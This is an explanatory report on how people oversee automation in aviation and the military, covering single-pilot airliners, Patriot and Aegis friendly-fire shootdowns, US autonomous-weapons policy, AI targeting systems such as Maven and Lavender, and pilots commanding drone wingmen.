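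On 28 September 2026, the American regulator, the FAA, said that it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two, and would withdraw the existing ones. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of smaller Citations also flown by one pilot. Since both groups had only one pilot, the comparison does not measure how much a second pilot improves safety. The FAA's other reason may be more relevant to airliners. It found missing records, improper training and falsified checks, so the conditions meant to make single-pilot flying safe were often not met.

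Manufacturers and unions both have an interest in whether airliners keep a second pilot. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, argues that smaller crews could cut costs without reducing safety if airlines introduce them properly. Matessa, the lead author, worked for Rockwell Collins, an avionics company. Airlines have been less committed. Forbes BiH reports that Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on a plan to fly with one pilot during cruise by 2025, while Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

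On the other side, *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), by the American pilots' union ALPA, partly credits two-pilot crews for the safest period in US aviation. Automation and training also improved in those years, so the record cannot show how much the second pilot contributed. ALPA also claims that more than a decade of NASA and FAA research shows that the risks of single-pilot flight far outweigh the benefits. The 737 experiment supports the narrower claim that airlines should not remove a pilot from today's cockpits.

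Evidence is missing on how often co-pilots prevent accidents. NASA's researchers pointed out that accident reports record the crews who failed, but nobody counts the faults and mistakes that crews correct.

### What AI assistants do now

Stanford University developed an AI "copilot" with the US Air Force that runs on an iPad and searches manuals and emergency procedures, so that a pilot facing an unfamiliar fault can get guidance within seconds. FlightGlobal reports that 24 students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through test scenarios with and without it, so that researchers could study how it affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults. The researchers used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to try in the air.

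Early in 2026, the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper. That report gives no results, so it offers no evidence that the assistant helps. A useful paper would show how much time the assistant saved and what pilots did when it found the wrong procedure. Their response matters because an automated checklist has already led pilots in a simulator to shut down the wrong engine.

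Searching may also be the easier part of the problem. The A350 pilots had clear checklists on their screens and said that following them was manageable. They found it harder to work out what the failures meant for the rest of the flight, and several wanted a system that would recommend a diversion airport. Such a system would reduce the pilot's workload, but if the pilot simply accepts its recommendation, nobody has checked the decision. It could act as a cross-check by letting the pilot choose first and then warning of any problem with the choice, such as a closed airport.

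Other projects automate the flying. FlightGlobal reports that Merlin Labs is working on military tankers and transports, including under a contract to demonstrate smaller crews. It also reports a $174 million Air Force order for a Reliable Robotics system that can fly a small Cessna through every phase of flight. Cargo aircraft are easier to start with than airliners because a failure puts fewer people at risk.

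EASA groups AI systems into three levels. At level 1, *assistance*, the system informs or advises, and the person decides what to do. At level 2, *human-AI teaming*, the system can also decide and act, but the person directs it, watches the results and can take over. At level 3, *advanced automation*, the system acts largely by itself, and the person may be able to override it, except in the most independent systems. By these definitions, the Stanford assistant belongs to level 1. A system that covers for an unconscious pilot has to work at level 3, because nobody is left to supervise it.

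*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards separate AI requirements for different parts of aviation. EASA's plan to try new cockpit technology with two pilots on board could also supply the missing evidence about what co-pilots contribute. Airlines could record each error that a co-pilot catches and check whether the software caught it too. If co-pilots keep catching errors that the software misses, they are still doing work that nobody has automated.

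## Human command over air defence and AI targeting

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with software that can fire missiles without them, while aviation regulators are still deciding whether software can replace one of an airliner's two pilots. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, and the US Navy's Aegis, a combat system on warships, both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. The two systems have nearly the same automatic modes, but the Army and Navy have used them differently. Both services have shot down aircraft by mistake.

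### Similar modes, different doctrine

The table follows a comparison by Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. IFF ("identification friend or foe") is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code.

| What the machine does | Patriot's name for it | Aegis's name for it | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the radar track | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels the track from its position, speed, emissions and IFF reply |
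| Labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine, with separate settings for IFF queries and false tracks | Can check the label |
| Picks out the threats | Semiautomatic engagement | Auto SM | Decides whether to fire |
| Fires | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Can halt the engagement |

The crew is in the loop in the third row and on the loop in the fourth. But in the third row, a crew member who decides whether to fire may be relying on an identification that no person has checked, and is then in the loop only for the decision to fire.

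Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and noted that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics said Army training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. On Navy ships, several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track, and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment may malfunction.

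Under the same manual, crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they did not receive the correct IFF reply. Crews that doubted the equipment were therefore not necessarily slower to fire. The documents date from different years, and the Navy manual came out three years after the service's worst mistake with Aegis, so they are only a rough guide to what crews did in 1988 or 2003.

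### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot was effective in its main role, missile defence, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

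The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to base on 22 March (23 March in some accounts). Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in what they thought was self-defence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They received no IFF reply from the Tornado, because either its transponder or the battery's equipment had failed. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide.

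The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. According to a later study by the Center for Naval Analyses, the operator accepted Patriot's recommendation to fire without checking it against the information he had. A human was therefore in the loop in the ordinary sense, but his approval did not serve as a check on the system.

The Defense Science Board blamed a chain of failures. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share their information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also thought that the largely automatic operation, and the training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen.

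### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

During those 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. When real threats are this rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of missiles and mislabels only 0.1% of aircraft. These accuracies are invented, and the calculation assumes one classification per flight. The share of alarms that are real is

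(9 × 0.99) ÷ (9 × 0.99 + 41,000 × 0.001) = 8.91 ÷ 49.91 ≈ 18%

The crew would see about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. An operator who has heard that the machine is "99% accurate" would probably guess that an alarm is almost certainly real.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 41,000 flights | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
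| 900 missiles, 41,000 flights | 891 | 41 | 96% |
| 9 missiles, 41,000 flights, and a second check that clears 95% of the mislabelled aircraft | 8.9 | 2 | 81% |

The second row shows why the Army's default mode made sense for the war it had planned for. With 900 missiles in the air, an operator who stopped to question each alarm would mostly delay correct shots. The classifier is equally accurate in both wars, but the operator should trust its alarms much less in the first.

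The third row shows the value of independent evidence, and how much the coalition lost when IFF failed. Checking the same radar track again would clear few aircraft if that track had misled the classifier.

Real Patriots must have been far more accurate per observation than this classifier. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the 60 batteries in the field had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At an error rate of 0.1% per observation, crews would have faced thousands of false alarms. Patriots actually fired on two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Even so, two of the eleven targets in these engagements were friendly.

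Firing can be the right choice even when most alarms are false. In the 18% case, there are 4.6 false alarms for each true one. A crew with no time to check would therefore do better to fire at everything than at nothing if a missile getting through would do more than 4.6 times the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Commanders in 2003 were worried about chemical warheads, so they might reasonably have accepted that ratio. The argument for human judgement is that a crew with even a minute and a working radio link may not have to choose between firing at everything and firing at nothing.

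The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army later changed its rules so that crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. According to Brookings, crews can still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do.

This rule would not have been enough to save either aircraft. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so both would have fallen under the rule for missiles. If the need for human judgement depends on the machine's label, the person is excluded when the label is most dangerously wrong. A better rule would also depend on how many missiles the enemy is firing and how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

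Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, suggests instead letting machines take more of the risk. An uncrewed platform can wait or move closer to identify a target because it has no crew to lose. This would help in cases like the Tornado shootdown, where the battery crew fired to protect themselves. It would help much less against a ballistic missile aimed at a town, because the people at risk are in the town.

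### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed these minutes from the ship's data tapes. Early on, an operator saw a brief IFF reply of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used, then announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on or near the airfield, because the operator had aimed the query there and had to move it by hand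 to follow the track.

The captain told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited, partly because his crew had detected no radar emissions from it. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. Between 15 and 12 miles out, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing steadily. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later explained that he trusted the people who had told him. The captain had less than a minute to decide, and he fired. The airliner was at about 13,500 feet, still climbing, inside its assigned air corridor.

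Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that does not fit. The ship was also turning hard at 30 knots, one of its guns had jammed, and books and equipment were falling off the desks. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

According to the official report on the Vincennes, Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly and the crew reported it wrongly. Kahn and colleagues go further, citing the case as one in which a crew rejected a machine's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject, and the case is not a good example of algorithm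 aversion. One person's mistaken label spread through the crew, and the adviser who should have checked it assumed that others had it right. Skitka's student pairs, who did no better than students working alone, had a similar problem.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both men concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew. But the military was investigating itself, and Crowe's position was awkward because he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

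One mistaken shootdown by Aegis and two by Patriot are too few to show which service's doctrine is safer, but they do show that transferring decisions from a machine to people changes where errors occur. The Patriot operators needed a reason to doubt the system when it classified friendly aircraft as missiles, while the crew of the Vincennes needed someone to check the airliner's altitude, which was already on the screen.

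### Did the fault lie in the software's development?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks both explanations start too late. His *Machine Failing* traces these accidents to the way the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, contractors write the requirements, then design the system, then build it, then test it. Users have little say until the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

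His best evidence concerns the altitude reading. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. He lost the argument, so operators had to work out the change in the middle of a battle by comparing altitudes taken at different times. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy examine displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The 153-page official report does not mention RCA.

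Ding also discusses a possible mix-up of track numbers. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's number with one that another ship was using, then given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. If so, crew members who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Nobody has established that this happened, but it would make the crew's mistake easier to understand. Aegis gave them no alert that a number had changed.

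The Patriot evidence is similar. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not fix the fault and the Army did not teach operators about it. Twelve years earlier, in the Gulf War, a Patriot at Dhahran failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its computer had been running for so long that a timing error had built up. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go that long without restarting the computer.

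Two older theories also fit parts of these cases. According to *normal accidents* theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. This fits the F/A-18 case, in which several Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce a false missile track. According to *high reliability* theory, an organisation can prevent accidents through experience, training and letting experts on the spot depart from procedure. This fits the inexperience of the Patriot crews. Ding accepts that all three explanations play a part, but argues that poor development can cause the complexity and leave crews unable to cope with it.

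He is convincing about particular faults, but less so about how many accidents a different way of buying software would prevent. The military used the waterfall model to develop most of its software in that period, including systems that never killed anyone by mistake. His only example of success with a different approach is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired it within hours when it began to fail, but it ran for only 17 days and did not control weapons. Users might not have foreseen the conditions of 2003 either, since the whole Army was preparing for heavier missile attacks.

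His explanation also affects who is to blame. More training will not help much if an operator has one minute to decide, a faulty label and no IFF. But commanders choose the default mode, and they can change it long before a contractor delivers new software.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it. By this definition, a Patriot in automatic engagement mode acts autonomously, even though an operator can stop it.

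The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not set a level or ban any particular type of weapon. American officials have treated "appropriate" as a flexible standard that depends on the weapon and the situation. Under this standard, which is closer to a human in command than to a human in the loop, a person need not approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, when deciding to switch the system on, where it may fire, at what, and for how long.

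The standard is sensible for a ship facing a dozen missiles at once, when nobody could approve each interception in time. But it is also easy to meet. An officer in 2003 could have said that the Army exercised its judgement by choosing automatic mode as the default, and the two shootdowns would still have happened. Judgement exercised in advance is only as good as the forecast behind it, so someone also has to notice when the forecast is wrong and change the mode.

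Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a revision that year added ethical principles, a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy at the time and told the publication that the revision was "not a major policy change".

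A larger change may be under way. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That made the deadline 3 September, but it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text. The Pentagon had also begun to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

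The directive also leaves a gap because it covers weapons that select and engage targets, whereas many military AI systems only recommend targets to a person. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not govern the use of AI in general or set specific tests for it, although the ordinary rules of engagement still apply. CSIS's analysis proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would bring targeting software under the policy even when a person gives the final approval.

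### Maven and Lavender

The US military's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help identify targets. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues report that a team of 20 in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the American command for the region reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces strike thousands of targets in a short period.

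These figures cover speed and staffing but not error rates, and the account of the Iran war comes second-hand from a journalist's reporting. Some of those 2,000 people presumably did work that a computer does better, such as copying coordinates between systems. Others could have noticed that a building had changed use or that two reports came from the same informant. Anyone assessing Maven should find out which of these jobs disappeared.

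Israeli forces used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend targets in Gaza and search databases of suspected fighters. The dispute over Lavender is about how carefully people reviewed its output. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was likely incorrect. Citing later reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They make the point in a footnote without investigating it themselves, so it weakens the early reports but does not disprove them.

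If the later account is right, longer reviews might not have helped much. Suppose a program lists 1,000 people who are each 95% likely to be fighters, so about 50 are not. A commander then lowers the required confidence, which adds 4,000 people who are each 80% likely to be fighters. About 800 of these are not, bringing the total to 850 non-fighters. An analyst could spend an hour confirming that each person meets the commander's standard and still approve all 850, because the important human decision was the commander's earlier choice of that standard.

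Shereshevsky, who helped run the experiments with Israeli personnel, is less worried about rubber-stamping than about the number of targets. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even if each strike is lawful, the total destruction could be far greater.

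He and Yuval Shany consider presuming that a strike based on such a system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit. They also consider allowing strikes that would harm civilians only if the target is high-value. Shereshevsky admits that this could encourage the other side to hide among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. His argument is theoretical, but the problem he describes would remain even if the system were perfectly accurate.

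### When is approval real?

A person's approval is a real check only if they have enough time, some evidence besides the machine's recommendation, and the freedom to refuse.

On Shereshevsky's figures, the time available to review each target can fall sharply. Ten analysts who each work 2,000 hours a year would have 200 working hours per target if there were 100 targets a year, but only about 66 minutes if there were 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. An hour may be enough to confirm that a known missile launcher has not moved, but perhaps not to establish who lives in a block of flats. Approvals are probably most hurried on busy days, when analysts have less than the average time for each target. An army could therefore set a minimum review time for each kind of target and limit strikes to the number its reviewers can assess at that pace.

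A reviewer needs evidence that is independent of whatever produced the recommendation. If a program flags a house because of phone data, a summary of the same data cannot confirm it, but recent video of the house might. In the Tornado case, the independent evidence would have been an IFF reply or a direct link to headquarters, and the crew had neither. The consoles on the Vincennes showed the correct altitude, but the adviser did not look at them. An approval procedure should make reviewers record what they checked, because access to evidence does not show that anyone used it.

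An operator's freedom to refuse depends on the consequences of refusing. The captain of the Vincennes used this freedom when he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point after announcing that he would fire. A junior analyst may have less freedom. If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, a tired analyst will tend to approve. Requiring the same explanation for both would remove that difference, but it would not help an analyst whose commander judges the team by the number of strikes.

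An outsider cannot tell from refusal rates alone whether reviewers are doing their job. If an analyst approves 200 recommendations in a row from a system that is right 99% of the time, there is a 13% chance that all 200 were correct. If the system is right 90% of the time, the chance is less than one in a billion. The outsider therefore needs to know the system's error rate to interpret an unbroken run of approvals, and that rate is hard to learn in war, particularly when the strike destroys the evidence.

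A more direct test is to add known errors to the target list. In an exercise, trainers could mix 20 false targets into several hundred real ones, at the pace and with the staffing of an actual campaign, and count how many the reviewers reject. Rejecting 18 would show that the reviewers are checking the targets, whereas rejecting none would show that they are only signing off on them. The trainers should not announce which sessions contain false targets, and they should keep the test out of live operations, where a missed false target could lead to a strike.

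## Fighter pilots commanding autonomous wingmen

Commanders can give an analyst on the ground more time to review targets if they accept fewer strikes. A fighter pilot who commands armed drones has to make some of the same decisions while flying. *Collaborative combat aircraft* (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and carry out tasks under human command. The US Air Force is now buying them.

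### From flying to commanding

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A, a CCA built by Anduril, in flight. The pilot sent broad tactical instructions and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes an earlier test with an older drone, the MQ-20, in which an F-22 pilot ordered tactical manoeuvres, moved waypoints, set up patrols and started simulated attacks. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* reports that an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 using a tablet-like control in the cockpit.

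The commander of a CCA chooses the task and its limits, while a pilot flying a drone by remote control chooses each turn. The table shows who makes each decision under current US plans.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to do, where, and within what limits | The pilot or another operator |
| Which way to turn, how fast to fly, which route to take | The drone's software |
| Which target to attack | A person |
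| Whether to release a weapon | A person |
| The steps of the launch itself | The drone's software, within limits set by the pilot |

The last two rows come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. It states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. It also quotes a general saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the parameters are narrow, such as one identified aircraft in the next 30 seconds. If a pilot could authorise attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area for the next 20 minutes, the software would be choosing the targets and the pilot would at best be on the loop.

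Human release of weapons is a principle of the programme, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. The principle also has a military drawback, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive permission to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) notes that future CCAs may respond to changes in battle faster and more effectively than people, and suggests that Congress may weigh the risks and benefits of relying more on autonomy. Pressure to relax the principle will probably grow if the drones perform well.

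### The programme in late 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and Anduril for the FQ-44. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the service wanted at least 500 by 2032. That month it also took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

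Both types have fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the second missile came from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep an aircraft hard to detect on radar. Both shots were at digital targets, so they show that the aircraft can carry and launch the missile on command, but give little evidence of how a pilot and a drone would fight an enemy who manoeuvres and jams their radios. Both types were due to take part in a December exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

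Funding is less certain than the targets suggest. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) says the company is building the aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans "mature".

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions. Six companies can compete to supply the software, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won funding for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All suppliers must follow a common, government-owned design standard so that the service can move software between aircraft types. A supplier receives its full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback. This gives companies a reason to listen to pilots, but also to build software that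 pilots like, and pilots may still rely on such software too much or too little.

### What flight tests have shown

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used dogfights to study whether pilots would trust a machine to fight. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real fighter has. It also made head-on gun attacks that pilots are not allowed to make in training because of the risk of collision.

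DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real flights in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so software can fly it. They made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the AI flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off. In its announcement, DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

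The tests showed that software could manoeuvre a real fighter close to another without breaking off, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail in service. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, that would be compatible with pilots needing to intervene on about 13% of flights. The safety pilots were also trained testers whose main job was to watch the AI, whereas a fighter pilot would have to watch it between other tasks.

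Researchers at the University of Iowa used a two-seat L-29 jet to measure pilots' trust in AI. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's steering commands by hand, so that the AI seemed to be flying from the back-seat pilot's point of view. The back-seat pilot managed a simulated battle on a screen while instruments tracked their head, eyes and bodily responses. A pilot who kept looking out of the window was probably checking the AI.

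A pilot who looks up less often may have well-calibrated trust or may be complacent. Researchers could tell which by making the AI fly badly on some runs and counting how many errors the pilots catch.

In Europe, Saab and the software company Helsing let an AI called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. The software manoeuvred in simulated long-range combat and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. Its role was closer to an advisory co-pilot for weapons and an autopilot for everything else. In Australia, an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025. A crewed fighter supplied the target data, and an operator on an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. Someone other than the nearby fighter pilot can therefore command a drone, which matters because fighter pilots have a heavy workload.

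### How many drones can one pilot command?

Robotics researchers estimate the number of vehicles that one person can control, known as *fan-out*, with a simple formula that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003:

number = (*t* ÷ *i*) + 1

where *t* is how long a vehicle can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *i* is how long each interaction takes.

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 20 seconds, one pilot can manage 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 drones. After dealing with the first drone, the pilot has 60 seconds to spend on the other three before the first needs attention again.

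The pilot in this calculation is busy every second and does nothing but command drones. A more realistic version adds the time that the pilot waits for a drone to reply (*w*), the time needed to remember what that drone was doing (*s*), and the share of the pilot's time that is free for drones (*f*):

number = *f* × (*t* ÷ (*i* + *w* + *s*) + 1)

Suppose waiting and switching each take five seconds, and the pilot spends half their time flying the fighter, watching for threats and talking on the radio.

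| What the calculation includes | Time for each interaction | Time free for drones | Number of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic formula | 20 seconds | 100% | 4 |
| Waiting and switching | 30 seconds | 100% | 3 |
| The pilot's own flying | 30 seconds | 50% | 1.5, so one |
| Some spare time as well | 30 seconds | 20% | 0.6, so none |

The last row draws on a 2007 simulator study in which Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets while doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness dropped significantly with 16 missiles. They suggested that people start to do much worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. If a pilot spends half the time flying, that leaves 20% for drones before reaching this threshold.

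The Navy personnel could control many more vehicles than the pilot in the table because a missile on course needs little attention and nobody was shooting at them. By the basic formula, commanding 12 vehicles requires each to be safe alone for 11 times as long as an interaction takes. The number of vehicles one person can command is therefore limited mainly by how long the software can be trusted without help. The pilot in the last row could command two drones only if each were safe alone for four and a half minutes.

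The Air Force assumed two drones per fighter when planning how many to buy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the total of 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) came from a notional plan to pair two with each of about 500 advanced fighters. The ratio is not evidence that a pilot can command two drones in combat.

Averages also don't show the longest delays. In the formula, the drones need help one at a time, but a new enemy radar could affect all of them at once. If four drones then each need 20 seconds of the pilot's attention, the last one waits a minute. At 250 metres per second, it flies 15 kilometres in that time, perhaps towards the radar.

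Engineers can try to shorten each interaction between pilot and drone. Sampson (2026), in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, describes a prototype helmet display from BAE Systems, which expects a pilot's job to grow from flying one aircraft to directing swarms of drones. A pilot could also give one order to a whole group, so that directing four drones takes no more time than directing one. But the pilot would then be treating them as one vehicle and might not notice when one behaves differently.

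### When a surprise may be correct

The time a pilot spends managing a drone is a poor measure of workload on its own if the pilot cannot tell whether the drone needs help. A test pilot who flew early Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) trials writes in War on the Rocks that one keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". He argues that telling whether a drone needed help was harder than dealing with errors.

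Pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a fault. If an autopilot turns left when it should hold its heading, something is broken or someone has set it wrongly. A conventional drone that loses its radio link follows a fixed list of actions its operator already knows. The software in a CCA may instead find a solution that nobody programmed or expected. Pilots who cancel every surprising action lose much of the software's benefit, but if they accept all of them, they will eventually accept a fault.

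He gives the example of a rectangular patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot flies round the missing corner. The software now has many more possible routes, and may cut across the corner to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. The pilot can't tell from the cockpit whether this is a clever way to patrol or a sign that the software has misinterpreted the boundary.

The wrong turn he overrode happened during the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The software had to hold a height and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. After the wrong turn, he ordered the aircraft onto a planned heading because another unexpected turn might have caused a collision.

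This case fits the old rule better than his new one, since the surprising action was wrong and he was right to cancel it. He also says an ordinary autopilot would have handled the task easily. One lesson is that designers should use fixed rules for simple limits such as boundaries and let learning software choose tactics within them, so that the pilot would have fewer surprises to judge.

Another accident shows that unexpected behaviour can have an ordinary cause. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance, and flights resumed on 21 May after a software fix. A supervisor who looked for a sophisticated explanation of the aircraft's movements would have wasted the few seconds available to respond.

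The test pilot wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for supervising such software on any aircraft. He says three volumes of CCA flying manuals exist in draft, but none teaches operators to judge whether a machine that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". His manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for people. For example, software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a strike mission more easily than to an area of another shape. Crews would compare the day's expected conditions with those in the training data and consider how much attention the operator can spare.

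He rejects an instruction to "expect the unexpected" as too vague and considers the detail too fine for Directive 3000.09. He also wants the people who fight with the drones, rather than senior leaders, to decide what is valuable.

He would express the risk as a probability. A pilot could then judge a surprising action by the earlier rule for unreliable automation, (1 − *q*)*G* > *qH*, with *q* now meaning the chance that the action is a fault. If a drone turns unexpectedly near other aircraft, a collision might do 1,000 times as much harm as a clever turn does good, so the pilot should cancel the turn unless the chance of a fault is below about one in 1,000. If the same drone is alone over the sea and a bad turn does only twice as much harm as a good one does good, the pilot can let it continue if the chance of a fault is below one in three.

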